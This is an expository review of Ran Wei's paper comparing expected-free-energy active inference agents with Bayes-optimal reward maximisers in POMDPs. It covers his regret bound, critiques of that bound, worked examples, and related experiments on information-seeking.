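# Ran Wei's "Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs"

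## The question the paper asks and the ideas it needs

Ran Wei's *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) compares two ways of specifying an artificial agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, a number for each situation and action, and the agent picks actions that maximise the total. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, replaces the reward with a probability distribution over the agent's possible observations, with high probability on the ones the designer wants. The agent picks actions that minimise expected free energy (EFE), which is lower for actions that lead to preferred observations and for actions that yield information.

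Wei was at VERSES Research Lab when he posted the paper in August 2024. He asks how much less reward an agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) will collect than the best possible reward-maximiser, in a task judged by reward. This shortfall is usually called the performance gap or regret. He proves that the credit EFE gives for information makes up for part of what a planner loses when it ignores what it will learn later.

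### Hidden states and beliefs

The paper makes the comparison in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for how each action moves the world from one state to the next. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) The agent sees only observations, which depend on the state but may be misleading.

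Take a robot that looks after a pump. The pump is either working or blocked, and the robot cannot look inside. A gauge on the casing either shows an alarm or stays silent, and it is right 80% of the time. Before any reading the robot gives each state a probability of 0.5. Then the alarm comes on. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of an alarm in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

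P(blocked | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A second alarm raises the probability of a blockage to about 0.94, while a silent gauge at the second reading would return it to 0.5. If the pump can also change between readings, a prediction of that change comes before the correction for the new reading. For example, if a working pump has a one in ten chance of blocking between readings, the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.82 before the second reading, and a second alarm then raises it to about 0.95.

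An agent in a POMDP can plan using its belief, which is its probability distribution over hidden states. Without beliefs, planning looks impractical, because the choice of action seems to depend on the whole history of actions and observations, as lecture slides from MIT (2025) point out, and that history keeps growing. The belief can replace the history because any two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new decision process, called a belief MDP, in which nothing is hidden because the agent always has access to its own belief. Wei translates both reinforcement learning and active inference into belief MDPs, which makes it possible to compare them.

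### Reward, and why the best policy explores

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief. Its score is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as the same reward now. A rough planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which here is 20 steps.

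The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest score when the planner allows for everything it will learn later. The value V of a belief b under that policy satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

V(b) = max over actions a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₒ) ]

R(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, and bₒ is the belief it would hold after taking that action and seeing observation o. To compute the sum, the planner works out the belief that each possible observation would produce and assumes it will then take the best action given that belief. This is closed-loop planning. Open-loop planning proceeds as though no future observation will change the agent's belief.

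This equation produces exploration without an added term. Suppose the pump's condition does not change, and the robot gets a reward of 10 for replacing a blocked pump, −10 for replacing a working one, and 0 for leaving it alone. Either choice ends the task. If the pump is equally likely to be blocked or working, acting at once has an expected reward of 0. Now suppose the robot can read the gauge first, for a reward of −1. The alarm shows half the time, which raises the robot's belief in a blockage to 0.8 and gives replacement an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The other half of the time no alarm shows, and the robot leaves the pump alone. The average is 3, or 2.85 after one step of discounting, and subtracting 1 for the reading leaves 1.85. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore reads the gauge. It would not do so if the reading had a reward of −3, because the information adds only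 2.85.

*Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards* gives a more everyday example, in which a traveller checks the traffic and then chooses a route. Checking doesn't bring the traveller any closer to the destination, but it helps them choose a better route. The Bayes-optimal policy needs no separate term for information, although Wei remarks that reinforcement learning seems at first glance to lack one that active inference has. Finding that policy takes a great deal of computation because the tree of possible observations branches at every step, and exact solutions are infeasible for all but small problems. An objective that takes less computation and produces some of the same behaviour would therefore be useful.

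### Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Roughly, the principle holds that everything an agent does, perceiving included, minimises a measure of misfit between the agent's internal model and its surroundings. For perception the measure is variational free energy, a standard tool in machine learning for approximating Bayes' rule. Minimising it over possible beliefs brings the agent close to the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and exactly to it if the family of candidate beliefs is rich enough. Action is harder to fit in, because the agent has to choose now and the observations that would show the misfit have not arrived. EFE is the quantity that active inference uses for that job. In its most common form, for a sequence of actions a, it is

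EFE(a) = − E[ log P̃(o) ] − E[ KL( Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a) ) ]

Both averages run over the observations o that the agent predicts if it carries out a. In the first term, P̃ is the preference distribution, which puts high probability on the observations the agent wants. The average of log P̃(o) is the pragmatic value of the actions, and it is high when the agent expects to see what it prefers. In the second term, Q(s | a) is the agent's predicted belief about the hidden states s before the new observation, and Q(s | o, a) is the belief after it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two beliefs are. Its average is the epistemic value, or information gain, which is how much the agent expects its belief to change. Both values enter EFE with a minus sign, so an agent that minimises EFE seeks both.

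The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip carries 0.693 of them. One reading of the pump's gauge, starting from even odds, carries 0.193 nats. Suppose the robot may either just read the gauge or first fit a new pump, which certainly works, and then read the gauge. The second option teaches it nothing, because it already has the answer. Which one has the lower EFE depends on how strongly the robot prefers a silent gauge:

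| P̃(silent) | Action | Pragmatic value | Information gain | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | read the gauge | −1.20 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | replace, then read | −0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | read the gauge | −0.71 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | replace, then read | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

With the strong preference the robot replaces the pump, and with the mild one it reads the gauge. The information gain is the same in both cases, and only its weight relative to the preference changes. The formula doesn't account for whether the robot will ever use what it learns, whereas the Bayes-optimal robot took a reading only to inform the decision that followed.

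### A formula with several justifications

Proponents of expected free energy (EFE) see it as an advantage that its two values are measured in the same units. Exploration bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, where researchers tend to add them by hand because they help. In active inference, the bonus is supposed to follow from the theory. The original argument starts from the claim that agents minimise free energy. An agent that expected itself to act otherwise would contradict its own nature, so it must expect to choose actions that minimise free energy in the future. Since future observations are unknown, it has to average free energy over the possible observations, which gives EFE.

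The weak point is the last step. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, wrote out what variational free energy becomes when one carries it forward in time in the most direct way, and got something else. They called it the free energy of the future (FEF). With the conditioning on actions left out, the two quantities are:

FEF = E[ log Q(s | o) − log P̃(o, s) ]

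EFE = E[ log Q(s) − log P̃(o, s) ]

FEF uses the belief after the observation, whereas EFE uses the belief before it, so EFE equals FEF minus information gain. Minimising EFE therefore rewards learning, whereas an agent that minimises FEF tries to reach its preferred observations while learning as little as it can, for the same reason that variational free energy penalises a belief for moving away from its starting point. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the information term in EFE is there "by construction". They did not think this made EFE useless as an objective, and they offered a replacement that keeps the term and derives it from the divergence between predicted and desired futures.

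The dispute is unresolved. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still defines EFE as the variational free energy that an agent expects to incur. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, denies that the standard formula is the expected value of any variational free energy, and traces the usual derivation to two approximations. One of them sets the belief after an observation equal to the belief before it. Taken literally, that would make the information gain zero, even though information gain is a well-known part of the formula.

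In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) collected four versions of EFE from the literature and looked for a single definition that would yield them all. One definition does, but nobody has justified it, and it rules out many of the preferences a designer might want to give an agent. Another has been justified but yields only two of the four versions, and neither is the split into pragmatic value and information gain.

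Another defence of EFE comes from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by Friston and colleagues, treats EFE as a quantity that picks out an agent's most likely path, much as a physicist finds a path of least action. Wei takes this argument seriously and calls EFE "far from being heuristic". But he adds that the derivation needs a "precise agent" assumption, under which future actions and future observations are equally uncertain, and that nobody knows whether real environments satisfy it. Nuijten's *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) recovers EFE, plus a complexity term, from ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, so that planning and perception use the same procedure. A sceptic could reply that this only moves the preference for information from the objective into the priors.

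Wei takes EFE as given and measures how far an agent that uses it falls short of a standard people already understand, so his answer holds whoever is right about where EFE came from. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which active inference agents solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as the classical algorithms. But scores on particular tasks don't establish a limit on how badly such an agent might do on the next one. Wei provides a limit, which he believes is the first for active inference agents in reward-seeking tasks.

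The drawback of the strategy is that it fixes the standard for judging behaviour in advance. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) holds that EFE makes behaviour optimal both as decision-making and as the design of informative experiments. Someone who accepts that will not see every loss of reward as a mistake, since the agent may have gained information in exchange.

### Where the question came from

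Wei had been writing about the problem for at least a year on his blog, which he keeps under the handle ran-weii. In a post of 30 July 2023 he compared two versions of active inference. In the 2012 version, the agent's model of how the world changes contains no actions. The agent predicts how things would unfold if it were behaving well, then picks the action whose next observation best fits that prediction. The 2015 version adds actions to the model and introduces EFE as a prior, so before any evidence comes in, the agent treats action sequences with low EFE as more probable. Wei noticed that if the model fits past observations well, this prior largely determines which actions the agent chooses. He also noticed that the designer has a lot of freedom in writing the prior, and that one possible choice produces an agent that avoids ambiguous observations and has no goals. He concluded that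 whether active inference does well on a task with rewards depends on whether the designer can specify a good prior. He also mentioned that he had tried in his thesis to connect EFE with expected reward, but had never validated the connection.

In a post of 7 September 2023, Wei reviewed several of the arguments above and called the origin of EFE an unsolved question. The best rationale he could find came from a reinforcement learning method with no stated link to active inference, whose objective also adds something like information gain to a reward. He was cautious about building on this resemblance because it depended on modelling choices that another designer could have made differently. He also noted that removing the information term from EFE leaves ordinary reinforcement learning with log P̃(o) as the reward, an observation that leads directly to the 2024 paper. In a third post, of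 24 November 2023, he discussed exploration and epistemic actions in POMDPs. By then he had moved from asking where the information term comes from to asking what it does for an agent that maximizes reward.

Wei also presented the paper at the NeuroAI workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The paper is theoretical, with definitions, proofs and discussion but no experiments. It deals with planning rather than learning. The agent starts with a correct model, including the right probabilities for how states change and how observations arise, and is uncertain only about which state it is in. Wei also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. "Exploration" here therefore means only gathering information about the hidden state. The robot may need to find out whether the pump is blocked, but it never has to find out how reliable the gauge is, unless the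 problem includes the gauge's reliability as another hidden state.

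## The proof that an information bonus makes up for naive planning

The equation for the Bayes-optimal policy adds up reward step by step as the belief changes, while EFE scores a whole sequence of actions fixed in advance. To compare the two, Wei first writes EFE as a belief MDP.

### Expected free energy as a belief MDP

He splits the EFE of a sequence into the EFE of its first action plus the EFE of the rest. Repeating the split gives a reward and a rule for how beliefs change. With the sign turned round, so that the agent maximises, they are:

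R_EFE(b, a) = R(b, a) + IG(b, a)

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

R(b, a) is the pragmatic value of the next observation, which Wei uses as the reward for every planner in the comparison. IG(b, a) is the information gain. The second line computes the next belief b′ without using an observation, so this is open-loop planning. Suppose the pump may block between readings, and a robot puts the probability of a blockage at 0.8. With open-loop planning, it plans its next step from a belief of 0.82, whatever the gauge may show. With closed-loop planning, it prepares for two cases, a belief of 0.95 after an alarm and 0.53 after silence. An EFE agent therefore counts the expected information gain from the next observation as a benefit, but plans the following step without using that observation.

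Open-loop planning takes much less computation than closed-loop planning, but it can earn less reward. By the formulas in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026), a problem with three actions and eight observations has about eight million closed-loop histories five steps ahead, but only 243 open-loop ones. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), when preferences are so strong that the information bonus no longer matters, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not beyond. It succeeds at one step because there is no later choice for an observation to improve.

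The bonus also gives the agent a reason to prefer situations where it has much left to learn. In an ordinary POMDP, the value of a belief is convex, so on average an agent does at least as well after learning something as before. Information gain, however, is concave, and it is highest when the agent is unsure and zero when it is certain. Wei warns that an agent rewarded for information gain may be "distracted" from its task.

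The open-loop rule depends on how one reads the formula for EFE. Wei predicts the hidden state at each future step separately, as does pymdp, a widely used active inference package. In an appendix, he instead predicts whole paths of states. The recursion then runs over states instead of beliefs, and the result is QMDP, an old heuristic for POMDPs that plans as if the hidden state will become visible at the next step. A QMDP planner therefore never gives up reward to gain information. If a QMDP robot in front of the unchanging pump could wait with no penalty, it would score waiting at 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and reading the gauge at 3.75, so it would keep waiting and learn nothing.

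### Three planners

Wei compares the Bayes-optimal policy, the EFE agent, and a naive planner that has the same reward as the Bayes-optimal policy and the same open-loop beliefs as the EFE agent. The table shows all three for the unchanging pump from the previous section, where taking a reading reduces the reward by 1 and acting immediately has an expected reward of 0. One nat is equal to one unit of reward.

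| Planner | Reward it plans with | Belief changes it plans with | Score for reading the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | reward | closed-loop | 1.85 |
| Naive | reward | open-loop | −1.00 |
| EFE | reward plus information gain | open-loop | −0.81 |

The naive robot's score for reading the gauge includes only the reward lost by doing so. The information bonus improves the EFE robot's score for reading the gauge, but not enough to make it choose that action. It would do so only if each nat of information counted for more than about 5.2 units of reward, an exchange rate the designer sets through the strength of the preferences. The proof concerns how far such a bonus can make up for the lack of closed-loop planning.

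### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966, when he asked how much reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty. For the robot, perfect knowledge is worth 5, because with it the robot would earn 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and without it the robot would earn 0. The fallible gauge is worth only 3 before discounting. Wei extends the idea to a sequence of decisions by subtracting the value of a belief under open-loop planning from its value under closed-loop planning. He proves that this difference is never negative, since an agent that plans to use its observations can always ignore them.

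Wei's definition differs from the one in Flaspohler, Roy and Fisher's 2020 paper, *Belief-Dependent Macro-Action Discovery in POMDPs using the Value of Information*, though he describes them as the same. His open-loop value ignores every future observation, while theirs ignores only the one in the current step and lets the planner decide again at the next. Flaspohler and colleagues use their definition to find stretches where a planner can safely save effort, and they describe when these occur. For example, a robot tracking a plankton bloom needs few observations while the current is smooth and predictable. It can also tolerate some error about the bloom's position when no beach is near, and it gains little from looking where its sensors are poor. Laouar and colleagues credit Wei with comparing planners that always use observations to planners that never do, but object that this comparison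 hides how the need for observations varies. They too let the planner switch between the two.

The next result, Proposition 5.2, connects the value of an observation to information gain. Write V_open for the value of a belief under naive planning, and bₒ for the belief after observation o. Then

0 ≤ E[ V_open(bₒ) ] − V_open(b′) ≤ (R_max / (1 − γ)) × √(2 IG(b, a))

where R_max is the largest size that a single reward can have, positive or negative. The argument for the upper limit starts with one decision. An agent that has seen o picks the action that is best given o. Suppose an uninformed agent took that same action. It could do no better than with its own best choice, so the advantage of having seen o is at most the difference between what the one action earns under the two beliefs. That difference is at most R_max times the total amount of probability that the observation moves. Pinsker's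 inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the probability moved to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the beliefs. Adding up later decisions, with discounting, multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − γ). For one reading of the gauge and a single decision, the limit is 10 × √(2 × 0.193) = 6.2, about twice the true worth of 3.

The proposition gives only an upper bound on the value of an observation. An observation that carries no information has no value, but a very informative one may also have none. If the gauge also displayed the pump's serial number, the robot could gain many nats of information and still make the same decision. Laouar and colleagues make a similar point against planners that reduce computation by merging similar beliefs, because two observations can produce very different beliefs that call for the same action. They add that the amount of uncertainty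 in a belief does not by itself determine the value of information at that belief.

The square root in Wei's ceiling also matters. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies a harder case, in which agents must learn how their world behaves, whereas Wei's agent knows this from the start. As a learning agent repeats an action, its remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, while the information gain from one more try shrinks with the number itself. After a hundred times as many tries, the error is a tenth of what it was and the information gain is a hundredth, so no fixed exchange rate between nats and reward can keep the two in proportion. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent with a fixed rate can, with constant probability, abandon the best action for good. They also prove that the square root of information gain works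 as a bonus when multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. Wei's ceiling has this form, but EFE adds the information gain without the root.

### From information to regret

In practice, the naive planner sees observations and updates its belief, but it doesn't plan on doing so. V_open therefore understates how well it will do, so comparing values doesn't settle how it would perform. Wei puts all three policies in the same POMDP, lets them all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and measures the reward they collect.

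For this he extends the performance-difference lemma, a standard tool for comparing two policies. Each planner has its own model of what actions are worth, and the lemma traces lost reward to errors in that model. The performance gap between the Bayes-optimal policy and another planner equals 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of three averages:

- how much the planner overrates the actions it takes, at the beliefs it reaches;
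- how much it underrates the Bayes-optimal actions, at the beliefs the Bayes-optimal policy reaches;
- minus how inferior those Bayes-optimal actions look to it compared with its own favourites.

The naive planner has the right reward, so it can go wrong only by ignoring the effect of observations. Proposition 5.2 bounds how much it underrates the Bayes-optimal actions. The central idea of the proof is that the EFE agent makes the same mistake, but its bonus raises its estimate of those actions and so cancels part of the error.

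To turn it into a theorem, Wei makes further assumptions. Assumption 5.3 requires preferences strong enough that, at the beliefs the Bayes-optimal policy reaches, the reward the agent gains by seeing an observation outweighs, on average, the information gain that the observation uses up. This reward gain has to come from choosing a better action, because the updated beliefs average out to the original one and so a fixed action has the same expected reward either way. Assumption 5.4 has two parts. The first is that the Bayes-optimal actions look no worse to the EFE agent than to the naive planner. Wei finds this reasonable because the bonus encourages behaviour like that of the Bayes-optimal policy, although that similarity is much of what one would want a theorem to establish. The second part is that every step carries an information gain of at least 2 nats. Since √(2x) is no larger than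 x when x is at least 2, Wei can then replace the square root with the information gain itself and subtract the bonus from it directly.

Theorem 5.5 then limits the two performance gaps as follows:

Naive: gap ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max G / (1 − γ)²

EFE: gap ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max G / (1 − γ)² − (C + 1) G / (1 − γ)

Here G is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy, and ε measures how much worse the Bayes-optimal actions look to the naive planner. The constant C caps how much more often either planner takes an action at a given belief than the Bayes-optimal policy does. The two limits differ only in the last term, which accounts for the benefit of the bonus. Wei concludes that EFE "approximates the Bayes optimal RL policy via epistemic value".

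### Testing the theorem

The calculations and objections from here on are not Wei's, apart from his reply at the end.

The theorem gives an upper limit for each gap, and a lower upper limit does not show a smaller gap. If one person owes at most £1,080 and another at most £1,040, the second may still owe more. Limits like these are informative when they are close to the true values, and here they are far away. Take a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward size of 3, an information gain of 2 nats and C = 1, the lowest value C can have. Leaving out the ε term that the two limits share, the naive planner's limit is

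2 × 0.9 × 3 × 2 / 0.01 = 1,080

and the EFE agent's is lower by 2 × 2 / 0.1 = 40, which makes it 1,040. But the total reward of any policy in this problem lies between −30 and 30, so no two policies can differ by more than 60. Both limits permit every possible outcome. The credit is about 3.7% of the term it reduces, and with a discount factor of 0.99, which suits longer tasks, it is about 0.3%.

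The ranking also depends on Wei's choice to take the absolute value of each term in the lemma. The naive planner never overrates its own actions, and the third term can only reduce its gap, so the overrating term and the third term can both be dropped. This leaves a limit of γ R_max G / (1 − γ)², without ε or C. In the example that is 540, about half the limit for the EFE agent, though neither planner has changed. The same simplification fails for EFE because the bonus enters the lemma twice. It makes the agent underrate the Bayes-optimal policy's actions less, but it also inflates the agent's estimate of its own actions. An agent that gathers more information than the Bayes-optimal policy would can lose reward this way, yet the theorem treats both effects as reducing the gap.

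A more basic difficulty is that C is finite only if the planner sticks to actions that the Bayes-optimal policy sometimes takes at the same belief. Otherwise, the ratio of the two frequencies has a zero in the denominator. Those actions are all best actions, so any planner that meets the condition already has a performance gap of zero, with or without a bonus. One could repair the theorem by comparing the planners with a nearly optimal policy that occasionally tries every action. But if that policy tried a given alternative one time in a hundred, C could easily exceed 100, and the limits would grow in proportion.

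The requirement of 2 nats per step is also hard to meet. Information gain cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of possible observations, and the logarithm of 7 is 1.95, so the agent needs at least eight possible observations. For the same reason, it needs at least eight hidden states. Those states must also keep changing unpredictably, because the agent would soon learn a fixed set of facts. The pump has two states, and a gauge reading provides 0.193 nats, less than a tenth of the requirement.

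The proof has a gap in Proposition A.11 of the appendix, where Wei adapts the ceiling on the value of an observation to an agent whose reward includes the bonus. He argues that information gain is concave in the belief, so it cannot rise on average after an observation. This is true for any one action, but it can fail when the agent chooses different actions after different observations. Suppose the pump has two gauges. One is wired to it and always right, the other shows alarm or silence at random, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Reading either gauge gives an expected 0.5 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Suppose a first observation then reveals which gauge is wired. The robot can now expect to gain a full bit by reading that gauge, although the proof requires that its expected information gain not rise.

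The inequality that this step was meant to prove still holds under Assumption 5.4. The EFE reward is never positive, because preferences are probabilities that add up to one, and never below −R_max, because information gain is never negative. All values therefore lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and 0, so no observation can change them by more than R_max/(1 − γ). With an information gain of at least 2 nats, the proposition's upper bound is at least twice that. The missing step doesn't invalidate the theorem here, but only because the bound is larger than any possible change in value.

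Wei calls the bounds conservative. He expects the EFE agent to do better than its bound, because seeking information should bring its behaviour closer to the Bayes-optimal policy in ways the theorem doesn't account for. He also points out that many POMDPs are easier than the case he analyses. In these, the agent soon learns what it needs, the value of information falls to zero within a few steps, and the three planners behave almost alike. That is plausible, but in those problems the information gain falls below 2 nats, so the theorem no longer applies.

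## Exploration in a worked example, in experiments and in later research

Under Theorem 5.5, the EFE agent gets the same credit for a nat of information whatever the information is about. A small example makes it easier to see when that credit leads the agent to a good decision. The example uses Wei's definitions but is not his.

### Two doors, a hint and a coin

A prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with even odds. The agent must open one door, and it gets the prize if it picks correctly. Either way, it then knows where the prize was. Before choosing, it can buy a hint that names the right door with probability q. Without the hint the agent wins half the time, and by following the hint it wins with probability q, so the hint is worth q − 0.5. The information in the hint is

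IG = 0.693 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The agent can also pay to learn how a fair coin landed in another room. The coin has nothing to do with the prize.

To work out what an EFE agent would pay, one needs an exchange rate between reward and nats. Wei sets it with the reward weight λ. The designer makes the preference for each observation proportional to exp(λR), where R is the reward for that observation. Dividing the agent's objective by λ, and dropping a constant, gives

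R(b, a) + IG(b, a) / λ

A nat therefore counts as much as 1/λ units of reward. The table gives the most reward each planner would give up, without discounting. The last column is for sophisticated inference, a later version of active inference that plans closed-loop but keeps the information bonus.

| Offer | True worth | Information (nats) | Naive | EFE | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
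| hint, q = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368/λ | 0.40 |
| hint, q = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082/λ | 0.20 |
| unrelated coin | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693/λ | 0.693/λ |

The naive planner won't give up any reward for the hint because its plan doesn't allow for the hint changing which door it opens. The EFE planner also leaves this out of its plan, but it counts the information in the hint as a benefit. It also expects to gain 0.693 nats of information from opening a door. Every plan ends with opening one door, so this amount cancels out when it compares plans.

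The EFE planner values the better hint at exactly its worth when λ is 0.92, and the weaker hint when λ is 0.41. The two values of λ differ because a hint's information falls faster than its usefulness as the hint gets worse. Close to q = 0.5, the information is about 2(q − 0.5)², so halving the hint's worth leaves only a quarter of the information. A bonus of √(IG/2) would be much more accurate here, valuing the hints at 0.43 and 0.20. The same square-root relation appeared earlier in Wei's upper bound on the value of an observation and in Kandemir and Çelikok's correction.

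Wei concludes that an EFE agent will follow a Bayes-optimal policy if λ is suitable, but the example shows that a suitable λ need not exist. Suppose the game has two rounds with separate prizes. One round offers the weaker hint for 0.19, and the other offers the better hint for 0.42. The Bayes-optimal agent buys the weaker hint and refuses the better one. An EFE agent buys the weaker hint only if λ is below 0.43, and refuses the better one only if λ is above 0.88.

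### Distraction, and what closed-loop planning cures

The coin is a simple case of what Wei calls distraction. With λ at 0.92, the right setting for the better hint, the EFE agent would give up as much as 0.75 in reward to learn how the coin landed. With λ at 0.41, it would give up as much as 1.69, which is more than the prize. Wei's remedy is to choose preferences strong enough that total reward outweighs total information. He notes that if λ is too low, the objective comes close to that of active sensing, where the whole purpose of the task is to reduce uncertainty. Whether the agent is distracted also depends on whether the environment offers irrelevant information.

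But raising λ also reduces how much reward the EFE agent will give up for hints. At λ = 100, it would give up less than a hundredth of a unit for the coin and less than half of that for the better hint. As λ goes to infinity, the agent becomes the naive planner.

Sophisticated inference separates the two effects. Its planner accounts for how the hint will change the agent's belief, so it calculates a smaller information gain from the door afterwards. The better hint provides 0.368 nats and leaves 0.325 to learn from the door, for a total of 0.693. Without the hint, the door provides all 0.693 nats. Because the total is the same either way, the bonus cancels, and the agent will give up reward for the hint only up to what the hint is worth. The standard EFE planner instead credits the plan that includes the hint with 0.368 + 0.693 = 1.061 nats, although there are only 0.693 nats to learn about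 the prize.

The coin's information doesn't cancel, because the agent can get it only by giving up some reward. Even information about the prize doesn't cancel if some plan avoids opening a door. Suppose the agent could take a certain 0.6 and never find out where the prize was. The Bayes-optimal agent would take it, since opening a door is worth only 0.5. With λ at 1, a sophisticated agent would open a door, which it scores at 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193.

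Wei is wary of sophisticated inference for a related reason. Its planning matches that of the Bayes-optimal policy, but the information term breaks the match, so he says that one can no longer view it as an approximation to that policy. The coin example supports this view, though the extra term does no harm in the basic two-door game.

The same example helps explain why standard active inference, even with infinite λ, maximises reward only one step ahead. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, by Da Costa and colleagues, proves that sophisticated inference maximises it over any finite number of steps. In the two-door game with infinite λ, neither agent would give up reward to look at the coin, but the sophisticated one still buys the hint and the standard one doesn't. Information then only breaks ties, so either agent would still look at the coin if looking were free.

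The proof for sophisticated inference works by backward induction. The planner finds the best last action for every situation it might be in, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Standard active inference instead adds up scores over whole action sequences, including sequences the agent would have no reason to continue once it saw what happened. Da Costa and colleagues also require the agent's beliefs to be exact. They note that the published algorithm for sophisticated inference generally approximates these beliefs to save computation, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on how good the approximation is.

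### Experiments

Before the theoretical paper, Wei had worked on an active inference model of human drivers, described in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included several employees of the driverless-car company Waymo, wanted a model that could stand in for people when developers test autonomous vehicles in simulation. They thought that theories from traffic psychology were imprecise or covered only particular situations, and that machine-learned models reproduced behaviour without explaining it. They modelled how drivers adapt to uncertainty, including when they divide their attention between the road and something else. Wei later cited the work among experiments in which agents resolve uncertainty before pursuing reward. It supports the idea that EFE produces recognisable information-seeking. However, a good model of a driver need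 not collect the most reward, so the work has little bearing on the performance gap.

Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts (2025), in *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference*, studied tasks where the goal is to find something out. They argue that standard EFE can't express such a goal directly, because the designer can state preferences only about observations. Two of the three terms in their starting formula together make up information gain, but the designer can't specify which facts matter. They therefore add a term for a chosen fact, such as whether a particular pipe leaks. The term works as though the agent had to guess the answer and preferred to be told its guess was correct, so free energy falls as the agent becomes surer of that fact. The agent still gets credit for learning other things, so the added term would make the coin relatively less attractive, but still appealing.

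In their first experiment, a robot had to check pipe A for a leak and reach the far side of a site before a deadline. A leak in pipe B could produce the same signal, unless the robot first went to switch off a pump. A long inspection was always accurate, and a short one was accurate 90% of the time. The experiment compared an active inference planner with a tree-search planner that received a large reward for finishing with little uncertainty about pipe A. Each planner had 100 runs, and both always arrived in time. When there was time for a long inspection, both ended with no uncertainty about the pipe. When the route left time only for short inspections, the remaining uncertainty averaged 0.15 for active inference and 0.49 for tree search.

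That difference may come from the baseline's all-or-nothing reward, because a planner with a graded reward did as well as active inference in the second experiment. In that experiment, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid had seven actions to approach a rock and find out which of three values the rock had. The robot started with 1.10 nats of uncertainty about the value.

| Planner | Uncertainty left, by position of the rock (nats) |
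|---|---|
| random actions | 0.89 to 1.02 |
| reward for reducing uncertainty | 0.00 |
| active inference, added term has no effect | 0.07 to 0.59 |
| active inference, added term at half strength | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| active inference, added term at full strength | 0.00 |

With the added term neutralised, the agent had only the ordinary information bonus, and for some rock positions it left about half of the uncertainty unresolved. Walraven and colleagues show that active inference can match an established method once the designer specifies which fact the agent should learn. They measured remaining uncertainty rather than lost reward, so they didn't test Wei's claim.

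*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) makes a comparison closer to that claim. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP in which the agent also gets reward for properties of its belief, such as certainty. The paper considers tasks where the agent gives up some reward for each observation and then commits to a final decision. It proves that, without discounting, sophisticated inference in these tasks gives the same policy as maximising reward plus information gain, with a weight of 1 on the information gain. Cooper and Velasquez tested this on six such tasks and four versions of RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to examine and collect. Their comparisons included POMCP, a widely used tree-search planner, and planning for reward alone over the same number of steps.

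They report that the bonus helped when the agent had several kinds of observation to choose from, and that it helped more in larger problems. On an 8 × 8 grid task called Tileworld, the success rate was 66.5% with the bonus and 2.5% without it. Planning for reward alone is optimal only if the planner looks far enough ahead, so these results don't contradict its optimality. A planner that stops too early misses some of an observation's later value, and a bonus can make up for that. Wei's argument is similar, but the planner's flaw there is open-loop planning rather than a short horizon.

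Cooper and Velasquez say that EFE removes the need to tune the weight, since both terms are in nats. But they take the rewards directly from the task, in units its designer chose. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the information bonus count for a tenth as much relative to the rewards, so the designer's choice of units already sets λ. In Cooper and Velasquez's search over weights, 0.5 earned the most reward in three of five tasks, and 1 in the other two.

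They also found that the agent explored too much in one simple task where the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a success. Their formulation has no information term for the final decision, so the cancellation from the two-door game doesn't occur. At λ = 1, their agent would give up as much as 0.40 + 0.368 = 0.77 in reward for the better hint. The extra exploration matters less when mistakes are very bad, because observing is then worthwhile anyway.

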